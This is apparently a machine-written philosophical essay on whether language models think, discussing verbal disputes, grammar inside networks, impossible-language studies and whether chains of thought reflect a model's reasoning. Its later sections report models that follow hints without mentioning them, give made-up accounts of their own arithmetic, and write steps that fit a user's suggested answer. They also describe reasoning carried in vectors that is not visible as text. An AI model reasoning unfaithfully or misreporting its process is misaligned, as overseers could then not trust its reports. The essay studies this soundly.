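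In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers says that, as a first approximation, a dispute is verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what an expression means. He gives the example of Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who insists that a whale is a fish although he knows that it has lungs and warm blood. Ishmael need not disagree with biologists about anything except what "fish" means.

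Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the parties still disagree about anything. People who argued about whether Pluto is a planet may have little left to argue about without the word "planet", since they agree about Pluto's size, shape and orbit. But people who disagree about whether a man is a murderer will probably still disagree about what he did, even if they can't use the word "murderer". The method can fail when a language has no other words for the subject, but we have many other words for what happens when people reason.

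Without using the word "thought", we can still ask whether the student built a linguistic structure before he drew his conclusion. We can also ask whether S.A.'s language faculty was working when he predicted what a stranger would expect, and whether healthy people make such predictions in the same way. Two people who answer these questions differently have a real disagreement, which evidence could settle. If they agree on all such questions and one of them still says that the student was not thinking, they disagree only about what "thinking" means.

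The two sides might also agree about every individual case but disagree about whether the linguistic cases form a natural kind. Rogelio Miranda Vilchis recommends distinguishing disputes about terms from disputes about concepts and disputes about things, and this one is about concepts. One side thinks psychologists will explain more if they treat linguistic structures separately, and the other thinks they will explain more if they group together everything people reason with. Because one of these concepts may prove more fruitful, the dispute is about more than how to use a word.

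Another of Chalmers's methods is to replace the disputed word with two new ones. Here, "thought₁" means any state with Dupre's three marks, and "thought₂" means any such state that is carried by a linguistic structure. The original identity hypothesis is that every human thought₁ is a thought₂, which may well be false. The narrowed version is that every thought₂ has a linguistic vehicle, which is true by definition. People can still disagree about how many human thoughts₁ are also thoughts₂. A defender of narrowing will say nearly all are. Someone who believes in several kinds of thought may agree, in which case they differ only over whether to call the rest "thoughts". Fodor would say none are, because on his view people reason only in Mentalese, and redefining "thought" cannot settle that disagreement.

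The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to explication in general because replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise only because everyday words are vague, and that it is no loss if those problems disappear when we use clearer words. His reply does not help here, because the main problem remains. Someone who asks whether S.A. could think without language wants to know how he worked out that a stranger would expect pills. We can ask that in exact terms without the word "think", and a defender who replies that S.A.'s reasoning does not count as thought has not answered the question.

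Chalmers also points out that some disputes about words matter because of what people do with the words, as when a court or the public decides whether an act was torture. "Thought" is such a word. If psychologists said that a man with severe aphasia did not think, and meant only that he reasoned without linguistic structures, his family or doctors could easily conclude that he should have no say in his treatment.

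## Whether language models have the kind of language the hypothesis requires

A man with severe aphasia may be thinking even though he cannot produce a sentence. According to the identity hypothesis, a person can also produce sentences without thinking what they express. A singer who knows no Italian can learn an Italian aria by ear and sing every sentence in it, but she has only the sounds, not the structures. On this view, spoken and written sentences are externalizations of thoughts, not the thoughts themselves, even when the speaker understands every word.

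A language model's fluent English therefore does not show that it thinks. But the singer can only repeat what she has learned, whereas a model can write sensible sentences that nobody has written before, so some process inside it must build them. If the identity hypothesis extends to machines at all, whether a model has thoughts depends on what that process is like. Rothschild's argument that models can reason about many subjects does not settle this, because it concerns what they can do rather than how they do it.

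### Three readings of the hypothesis

There are at least three ways to apply the hypothesis to machines. On the biological reading, thoughts are products of a human faculty, which belongs to a particular kind of body. No model has that faculty, so no model thinks. This answer is easy to reach but not very informative, since it would also apply to a machine that did everything people do with their thoughts.

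On the structural reading, thoughts are the products of any system that builds the same structures in the same way. How a system builds them matters because two systems that produce the same sentences can have different I-languages. To produce thoughts in this sense, a model would have to combine words into units and those units into larger ones, as Merge does, and the units would have to determine what the sentence means.

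On the public-language reading, thinking is the competent use of a language such as English. The linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, find it hard to deny that the leading models have some understanding of language, given the long and coherent conversations people now have with them. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, denies that models are language users in the sense that Chomsky took from Descartes. In this sense, language users can say an unlimited number of things, and what they say suits the situation without being caused by it. Carchidi argues that models do not reproduce this combination, but he accepts that nobody can explain it scientifically in people, which makes it hard to test for in a machine.

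In any case, the public-language reading abandons the hypothesis as Dupre states it, which concerns only I-languages.

| Reading | What a model would need | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Biological: thought is the product of a human faculty | A human language faculty | No model has one |
| Structural: thought is the product of any system that builds the same structures in the same way | Units built by something equivalent to Merge, which determine meaning | Undecided |
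| Public-language: thought is the use of a shared language | Competent use of a language such as English | The leading models largely qualify, unless use must also be free in Carchidi's sense |

### Why the human case does not settle the matter

Dupre compares the identity hypothesis to the discovery that lightning is an electrical discharge. Discoveries like this do not always extend to new cases. Human blood carries oxygen on haemoglobin, but octopus blood uses a different protein, which contains copper. And haemoglobin stored in a bottle does not supply anybody with oxygen. Similarly, even if every human thought is a linguistic structure, a machine might think without such structures, or have them but not use them to think.

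What the hypothesis implies for machines depends on why linguistic structures count as thoughts in humans. They might count because a certain organ produces them (the biological reading) or because of how they are built and what they do (the structural reading). It is hard to decide between these readings by studying humans, because healthy people always have both the organ and the structures.

Dupre's account of thought fits the structural reading better, because none of his three marks of thought mentions biology. He also allows that some animals might think in non-human languages, which the biological reading rules out.

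### Grammar inside the network

On the structural reading, it matters whether models represent how words group together or only which words tend to follow which. Checking that a model gives grammatical sentences higher probabilities is not a reliable test, as Futrell and Mahowald (2025) show in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common.

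Researchers test a model's grammar by comparing sentences that differ in only one word. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. GPT-2 gets all but a few such cases right, while people choose the right verb form about 85 per cent of the time.

A model could still pass such tests by a shortcut. Turning "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question means moving the second "is" to the front, because the first belongs to the clause about barking. Early networks trained on question formation learned to rely on word order instead of structure. Futrell and Mahowald report that networks later learned the structural rule from the same examples when trained with a more realistic method. This shows that a network can learn the structural rule from strings alone,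 but not how the network applies it.

To find that out, researchers alter a network's internal calculations and see how this affects its output. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) gave six models sentences in English, Italian and Japanese. Some sentences followed normal grammar, while others followed rules based on word position, such as putting "doesn't" fifth, as in "a woman reads a doesn't chapter". After ten labelled examples, the model had to judge whether a new sentence followed the rule.

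The researchers estimated which of the network's internal values, which they call neurons, most affected its judgements. They took the top 1 per cent for each rule and found much more overlap between two normal rules than between a normal rule and a positional one. They then disabled those neurons by replacing their values with averages. Disabling the neurons for normal grammar damaged judgements about normal grammar more than disabling the neurons for positional rules did, and the reverse held for judgements about positional rules. Disabling random neurons did less damage than disabling either group. The neurons for normal grammar also affected judgements about sentences made of invented words, so they were not responding only to familiar vocabulary.

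The experiment shows that the models do not process all rules alike. It is weaker evidence that they build hierarchical structures, because the researchers made every ungrammatical sentence in the normal grammars by swapping the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a". A network could reject that sentence merely because English sentences do not end in "a".

Sentences with a phrase missing from its usual position provide a stricter test. In "Which book will John read?" and "That book, Marta loves", the verb's object is at the front instead of after the verb. Generative linguists usually explain both with the same operation. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) investigated whether language models have a corresponding mechanism. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes interventions on the language model Pythia-6.9B that gave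 evidence that seven such constructions share a representation. Common constructions such as questions contributed more to this representation than rare ones such as "That book, Marta loves".

This result would be expected if the network had learned something general about displaced phrases. But the effect was stronger when both sentences were about living things, or both about inanimate ones. Merge joins words regardless of whether they stand for living things, so the network's mechanism seems less abstract than Merge.

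McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, offer the most detailed account of how a network could represent who did what. A network represents a sentence as a long list of numbers, called a vector. If it simply added up the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", the total would be the same for "dogs chase cats". McCoy and colleagues propose that networks combine each word with its role in the sentence before adding. If *fᵢ* is the vector for a word and *rᵢ* the vector for its role, the representation is

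*W*(Σ *fᵢ* ⊗ *rᵢ*) + *b*

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid. *W* and *b* rescale and shift the total without affecting which word has which role. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). With cats as subject and dogs as object, the summed grid has 1 and 2 in its first column and 3 and 1 in its second. Swapping the animals swaps the columns, so the two sentences get different representations.

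McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to seven language models and found that they could replace a model's own representations with calculated ones while changing its output very little. When they edited a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to change the role of "clever", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The equation also worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject when they had fitted it only to sentences in which "scientist" had other roles. These networks became systematic in this way through training, though Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that nothing about networks as such would make them so.

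This is good evidence that models represent words and their roles separately. But the same kind of equation also fits a model's representations of arithmetic, logic and computer code, so it may describe a general method of combining symbols, which would fit Fodor's view as well as it fits the identity hypothesis. A list of roles also doesn't show that the model first joined "chase" and "dogs" into a unit and then joined that unit to "cats". To show that a model uses something like Merge, researchers would need evidence that it builds such units and uses them to build larger ones.

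### Languages that people supposedly cannot learn

Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in 2023 that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language breaks a restriction that the human language faculty is supposed to impose, for instance by having a rule that depends on counting words. If models learned such languages as easily as real ones, that would suggest they lack whatever makes human languages the way they are.

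In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues, who included Futrell and Mahowald, tested this by training copies of GPT-2 from scratch on English and on altered versions of it. In some versions they shuffled or reversed the words, and in others they moved a grammatical marker a fixed distance from its verb. They compared the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text of *N* tokens:

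perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Futrell and Mahowald report that every altered version was harder to learn than English.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that several versions were almost as easy as English and that the two hardest were poor tests. One shuffled each sentence's words at random, leaving no word order to learn. The other used a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, which amounts to many languages in one. This second criticism seems right, because a model that reads from left to right does not know how long a sentence will be and so cannot tell which shuffle applies. Its difficulty may have nothing to do with human grammar.

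Studies of more languages have not settled the dispute. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on twelve languages and altered versions of each. GPT-2 learned each real language more easily than all its altered versions, except in Italian, where swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. But it learned English shuffled in groups of three tokens more easily than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic, so the results did not cleanly separate possible from impossible languages.

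Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, made six alterations to each of nine languages. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what one would expect by chance. They accept that their changes to tokenization and some training settings could have affected the result, but add, reasonably, that a measure of what languages are possible should not depend on such settings. They also found that reversed English was slightly easier than English, but *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 ended with more than twice the prediction error on reversed text as on normal text, though with only one training run for each language.

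Reversed English is also a strange example of an impossible language for someone who believes in Merge, and rules that require counting are better tests. "The dog chased a cat" becomes "cat a chased dog the", which keeps the words of each phrase together. Merge doesn't order words, so the reversed sentence could have the same structure as the original and differ only in externalization. Ziv and colleagues agree that full reversal does not directly conflict with hierarchical structure, but they think it breaks other universal restrictions, including those on what pronouns can refer to.

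In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 with larger models. The table shows the percentage by which perplexity was higher on altered English than on comparable unaltered text.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 39.3 |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3 | 36.6 | 17.0 |
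| Marker moved to four words after the verb | 32.9 | 13.2 | 1.2 |
| Words reversed after a random point | 9.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 |

Except with random shuffling, the differences were smaller in models with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Jia and colleagues conclude that these larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar. But the larger models had already learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text before training on the altered English. A person who knows English can also learn to read it with a marker in the wrong place. The study shows that large models can adapt their English to strange rules, but it provides little evidence about whether they could have learned such a language first.

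Training may also be able to give models a preference for human-like languages. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model first trained on artificial structures that its designers based on ideas about the human language faculty. They interpret their results as evidence that this training biased the model towards natural languages over impossible ones. If so, the lack of such a bias in ordinary models is not a permanent limit on neural networks.

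The evidence about humans is mixed. Chomsky relies on Moro's brain-imaging research, but Futrell and Mahowald point out that in a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso, Moro and others, participants learned an invented version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, however, describe the same study as finding that people were more accurate with the real rules. Evidently, adults at least can learn some "impossible" rules, perhaps by treating them as puzzles.

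Ease of learning is therefore a poor test for the structural reading. A person who solves a positional puzzle still has a language faculty, and a model that learns a positional rule could still process ordinary English in a human-like way. A better test is whether the model uses the same mechanism for both. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that the two rely on partly separate neurons, which suggests that it does not. This is closer to the human result than Chomsky's remark would suggest.

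### Whether training on strings rules out structure

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, think that models and people differ in principle. They describe models as probabilistic systems that analyse "flattened" strings of words, and compare them to the mathematician Andrey Markov's 1913 count of vowels and consonants in a poem by Pushkin. They write that human language comes from an internal system that generates hierarchical "thought structures", which people may or may not externalize. This comes close to stating the identity hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true and models have only strings, then on the structural reading models have no thoughts.

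Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system can learn from strings and still represent more than strings. Children hear only sounds, but nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. A system that uses probabilities can also be hierarchical, since one can attach a probability to every rule of a grammar that builds nested phrases. This reply defeats the argument from principle, but it does not show that any particular model builds the structures that people build. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that models' analyses of sentences can be wrong and may not extend to new cases as people's do.

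Bolhuis and colleagues also emphasise how much text and electricity models need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while one data centre in Memphis reportedly needed 70 million. These are good reasons to doubt that models learn as children do, but a trained model could still have grammatical structure, because different histories can lead to the same result. The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro make a similar point in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*. They compare a model's training to the evolution of the human language faculty, and conclude that a model's success is no evidence against an innate grammar in children. They also suggest that a model might evolve an internal representation of language similar to the one people are born with. The comparison is loose, because mutations are random and training adjusts each number in the model in whichever direction reduces the error,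 but the point that different histories can lead to the same result does not depend on it.

The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi drew the opposite lesson from the models' success, arguing in 2023 that models are themselves theories of language and that they refute Chomsky's approach. If he were right about human beings, the identity hypothesis would lose the account of syntax it depends on. Futrell and Mahowald reject this conclusion too, since a working model does not explain why human languages are the way they are. They do think the models' success favours the tradition that explains language by patterns of use, because models came out of that tradition and drew little on generative grammar. But they say it would be a striking victory for generative linguists if models turned out to have learned the structures those linguists propose.

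Dupre's ambiguous sentence about the keys in the basket could help test for such a victory, since a longer story can make clear which of its two structures is meant. Researchers could look for a difference in how a model internally groups the words, swap one grouping for the other, and ask the model where the keys ended up. If the answer changed, and the same edit worked for other ambiguous sentences with different words, the model would be using grammatical structure to interpret the sentences. The researchers would still need to check that they had changed the grouping and not just the model's record of where the keys were.

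## Whether a model's written reasoning is its thinking

Even if a language model builds grammatical structures as it reads, it may reason in some other form. The reasoning it writes before an answer may not be how it reached that answer, just as people can write out steps for a conclusion they reached another way. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to ask whether a chain of thought causes the answer or only puts into words a calculation the network has already done.

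### Four things a chain of thought could be

A model can work out how many eggs are left by writing that two dozen is 24 and that 24 minus 3 is 21.

These words could be the vehicle of the model's thinking, in which case the thought that there were twenty-four eggs exists nowhere else in the model, and the model needs the words to get from there to twenty-one. They could instead be an aid, like pen and paper for someone who does each step of a long sum in her head and writes down the result so that she can go on to the next. They could be a report, which accurately describes a calculation inside the network but doesn't contribute to it. Or they could be a by-product of learning from worked solutions, which neither contributes to the calculation nor describes it.

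The table shows what we should expect in each case if researchers interfere with the text before the model answers.

| Role of the text | Changing "twenty-four" to "thirty-four" | Deleting the steps | Replacing the steps with meaningless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The answer becomes thirty-one | The model cannot work out the answer | Same as deleting them |
| Aid | The answer becomes thirty-one, unless the model notices the mistake | The model still solves short problems but fails on long ones | Same as deleting them |
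| Report | No change | No change | No change |
| By-product | No change | No change, or a worse answer if writing gave the network more chance to calculate | No change |

It is hard to tell whether a model's written reasoning is a vehicle of thought or an aid to it by testing whether the answer depends on the text, because it can in either case. Following Carruthers's distinction between a tool and a vehicle, researchers could ask whether the network could have had the thought without the words. To tell whether the text is a report of the model's thinking or a by-product of it, they have to compare the text with what the network calculates.

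### Changing the steps

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The researchers cut chains of thought short, added mistakes to intermediate steps and paraphrased them. Paraphrasing is a useful check because a model that relies on what a step means should do equally well when the step is reworded. *Lie to Me* adds that how well a chain of thought reflects a model's reasoning depends on the task and the chain's structure as well as the model.

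Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, made a more drastic change by replacing a model's written steps for one question with the steps for another. They tested four models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The models got between 63 and 75 per cent right with their own steps, and between 24 and 43 per cent right with the steps for another question. Guessing would give about 25 per cent.

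In these models, then, the text affected the answer, but it's less clear that the models followed the steps. The borrowed text probably included its conclusion, and a model that just copied this conclusion would do as badly as one that followed the steps. A more informative test would be to change one intermediate step and see whether the later ones change to match.

Models can also benefit from meaningless text. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that many leading models solved some simple artificial problems more accurately after a fixed stretch of irrelevant text. Pfau and colleagues had found in 2024 that models needed special training to benefit from such text, but Greenblatt reported in 2025 that recent leading models did not. Part of the benefit of writing may therefore not depend on what the words mean.

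### Easy questions and hard ones

A network has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have calculated, so the network can carry out only a limited number of successive steps before it produces the next token. It can then start again from the first layer with that token as part of its input. Similarly, a person might multiply 7 by 8 in her head but need paper to multiply 4,783 by 6,219. We should expect a model to depend on its written steps when a problem has too many stages to fit into its layers, and not to need them when it can recall the answer or calculate it in a few steps.

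Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found roughly this pattern in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They stopped each chain of thought at various points and tried to discover the model's final answer in three ways:

- A small classifier, called a probe, predicted the answer from the network's internal numbers.
- The model had to answer immediately, without writing any further steps.
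- Another model read the text so far and judged whether it had settled on an answer.

On MMLU, where most questions require only recall, the probe and the forced answers were already quite accurate when the model began to write, but the model that read the text could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually, much as one would expect if the model was working out the answer as it wrote.

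Boppana and colleagues measured this contrast by comparing how fast the probe and the reader became more accurate as the text grew longer. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on the harder questions. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so its text was a less reliable guide to its progress than DeepSeek-R1's, even on the harder questions. A probe can pick up information that a model doesn't use, but the forced answers avoid this problem because the model itself gives them.

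A question that is hard for one model may be easy for another. On MMLU, the probe was accurate early in the text for the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. For a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the text. The larger model probably recalled facts that the smaller one had to work out.

Some of the extra writing does reflect changes inside the model. Boppana and colleagues found that models wrote things like "wait" or went back on an earlier step almost exclusively in answers where the probe also showed a large change, though the two did not consistently happen at the same moment. Stopping the model as soon as the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80 per cent on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. So even on hard questions, some of the writing comes after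 the model has settled on its answer.

How much written reasoning helps also depends on the subject of the problem. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of reasoning tasks, compares o3-mini, which writes long chains of thought, with the general-purpose model GPT-4o. The paper reports that o3-mini's advantage was greatest in counting, planning, arithmetic and algorithms, and smallest, sometimes negative, in tasks that mostly involved common sense, humour, sarcasm and causation. The two models differ in more than how much they write, so this is only indirect evidence about written steps.

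Writing doesn't always help with complex problems either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares models on questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. At the highest level of complexity, a reasoning model solved 49 problems that a non-reasoning model failed, but the non-reasoning model solved 39 that the reasoning model failed. These problems seem to have many steps, yet writing at length sometimes led the model to a wrong answer. We can use the number of steps in a problem to judge when a model may need to write, but not whether what it writes will be useful.

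### Hints that models do not mention

If a chain of thought is a report, it may be incomplete. Researchers often test this by giving a model a hint and checking whether the model mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which a model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then repeat the question, adding that a Stanford professor favours another option, which they picked at random. If the model switches to that option, the hint has probably influenced it, and the researchers can check whether its chain of thought says so.

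A 2025 Anthropic study tested whether reasoning models mention such hints. Boppana and colleagues cite it among the evidence that chains of thought do not always reflect what happens inside a model. *Lie to Me* describes another study, which found QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training. That study used only hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion.

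A model that follows a hint without mentioning it has given an incomplete report, but it could still be thinking in the words it writes. A juror may believe a witness because of his accent without ever thinking about the accent. Her conscious reasoning about his evidence is still thinking, although it leaves out one of its causes. Similarly, the hint may affect which steps the model writes, and those steps may then lead it to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint, and points out that a model may mention a hint that did not influence its reasoning.

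### How one model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can check a model's report of its reasoning more directly if they know how it reached its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, does a simple sum. The researchers built a substitute for part of the network out of "features", units that tend to respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They traced the connections between these features, then checked their findings on various tasks by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

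When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two routes at the same time. One approximates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and the model has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

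The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. Its reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Children learn this method at school, but the model didn't use it. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model produced 95 in this longer exchange, and found the same features active. They explain the mismatch by the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its explanation imitates those in its training text, which people wrote about their own method.

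So a model can seem to report its reasoning sincerely and still get it wrong. But the explanation came after the answer, so it was not a chain of thought. If the model had written out the school method of addition first, it might have used those steps to find the answer, even though they don't describe how it adds when it answers immediately.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that the same model can write steps that it uses to find an answer in one problem and steps chosen to fit a suggested answer in another. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, its internal features showed that it used the square root of 64, and it still found the correct root when the researchers varied the suggested answer. In the other problem, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it cannot calculate that cosine directly. When the user claimed to have got 4, the model worked backwards, divided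 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. When the user suggested a different answer, the model wrote steps that led to that answer instead.

Lindsey and colleagues say this method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are successes. The addition example shows that a model's account of its reasoning can be wrong, but not how often.

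### Concepts shared between languages

If a model's thinking consisted entirely of words in a public language, it should use different representations in English and Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by asking a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used many of the same features in all three. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in every version, though only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

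The researchers then altered one part of the calculation at a time. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. When they replaced "small" with "hot" in the same way, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. When they changed only the features that track the language, it gave the same answer in a different language. The synonym features were not a perfect match, since the researchers had to make them about six times as strong as normal.

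They also compared features across translated paragraphs on many subjects. Features in the early and late layers depended heavily on the language, while those in the middle layers overlapped more across languages. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. The shared features were still more directly connected to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

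Anthropic takes the shared features to suggest that Claude has "a kind of universal 'language of thought.'" The features are good evidence that Claude doesn't reason only in the words of the language it is writing. But under Dupre's version of the identity hypothesis, speakers of different languages would also share their inner structures and differ mainly in vocabulary and externalization. A network with largely language-neutral middle layers, and early and late layers that handle particular languages, would fit Dupre's view and Fodor's equally well.

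### Words that the model does not write

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues described a way to find some of the concepts a model uses silently, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At each layer *ℓ* and token position *t*, the network has a list of numbers, *h*(*ℓ*, *t*). The researchers measured how a small change in this list would affect the final layer at that position or any later one, *t′*, and averaged the results over a thousand passages:

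*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)

The numbers in the final layer determine which token the model is likely to write, so multiplying *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) by *J*(*ℓ*) and converting the result in the usual way gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A high score means the model's current state would, in general, make it more likely to write that token now or later. The concept may never appear in the model's answer to the current question.

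In one test, the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" got a high score in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the model answered "6". In 50 problems with one unstated step like this, replacing the step produced the answer that matched the replacement 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

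The researchers also replaced the answers directly, to check whether the representation of "ant" already contained the number six, in which case the model would not have used "ant" as a step. Replacing the unspoken step took effect in earlier layers than replacing the answer did, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and the number of legs afterwards. Opus 4.5 seemed to go through two silent steps when it worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The number 21 reached the top of the scores first, then 42, and finally the answer, 49.

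A model can also use the same representation for several kinds of inference. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China", the model changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements worked in 76 of 192 cases. Doubling their strength raised this to 101. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

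When the researchers suppressed the strongest of these representations, the model did much better on school maths problems if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer directly. They suggest that the model was writing down what it would otherwise have kept in its internal states. If so, the thought that two dozen is twenty-four does not depend on the written sentence, because the model can represent that intermediate result without writing it. In Carruthers's terms, the sentence would then be an aid to the thought rather than its vehicle.

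On long problems, a model may have to write out its reasoning because it has no other way to get a result back to its first layer. The network can use a written word only by turning it back into numbers and calculating with those, so the word passes a result from one round of calculation to the next. Needing the text therefore doesn't show that the model's thinking consists of it, just as needing paper for a long multiplication doesn't show that a person's thinking consists of the marks on the page.

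### Reasoning in vectors

If words only carry results from one round of calculation to the next, a model might be able to do without them. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut, in which the model skips choosing a word and uses the vector, or list of numbers, from its final layer directly as the next input. It repeats this several times, then writes its answer in words. The model first learns to reason in text, and training then replaces more and more of the written steps with vectors (*Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, 2026).

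*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) puts the comparison in general terms. Given a question *q*, a model produces some intermediate reasoning *r* and then an answer *a*:

*r* ~ *p*(*r* | *q*), then *a* ~ *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*)

The symbol ~ means that the model draws the item on the left from the probabilities on the right. In an ordinary chain of thought, *r* is a series of tokens, while in Coconut it is a series of vectors that the model produces one at a time. Other methods refine all the vectors together.

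A vector can carry much more information than a word. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), while a vector may contain thousands of numbers. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that the extra room can hold useful information that words would lose, but also noise. Hao and colleagues found that a single vector could represent several possible next steps, so the model did not have to commit to one too early. Coconut did better than written steps on some logic problems that required a lot of search.

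Later methods are more closely tied to words. CODI, which *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies alongside Coconut, trains a model to match its vectors to the internal states of a model that writes out its steps. SoftThinking feeds back a weighted mixture of the vectors for possible next words. If the model gave "add" a probability of 0.7 and "multiply" 0.3, the next input would contain both in those proportions. *LaTER* (2026) describes a method that first explores a problem in vectors and then works out the answer in text. When translated into tokens, the vectors from the early stages are often just blank lines.

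Models may not always use the vectors to reason. Zhang and colleagues repeated their swap with models trained to use Coconut, giving each model the vectors it had produced for a different question. Accuracy never changed by more than 3.4 percentage points, and in Llama 3 8B it went from 60.9 to 61.0 per cent. They concluded that the models hardly used the vectors and answered the questions directly.

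But Zhang and colleagues tested the swap on MMLU, although the models had learned to reason on logic problems. Boppana and colleagues found that large models often have their answers to MMLU questions before they write anything, so MMLU is poorly suited to detecting a long chain of reasoning. These models could apparently answer most of the questions without any useful steps, yet swapping their written steps for text from another question misled them badly. A written step can therefore influence an answer that the model could have reached without it.

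*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) similarly argues that researchers may be able to read something meaningful in a vector even when the model takes a shortcut and doesn't use it. The study therefore treats a vector's influence on the answer as a matter of degree and tries to find which parts of the vector have that influence. We need this kind of evidence before we can say that a model thinks in vectors.

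Even a model that reasons in vectors may still be reasoning in language. The identity hypothesis locates thought in linguistic structures that exist before anyone turns them into words, and a vector that a model has not turned into a word could carry such a structure. Vectors that represent several next steps at once are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. A mixture of "add" and "multiply" is more like being undecided between two thoughts, whereas the thought that one should either add or multiply is a single proposition.

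### Whether these states resemble Mentalese

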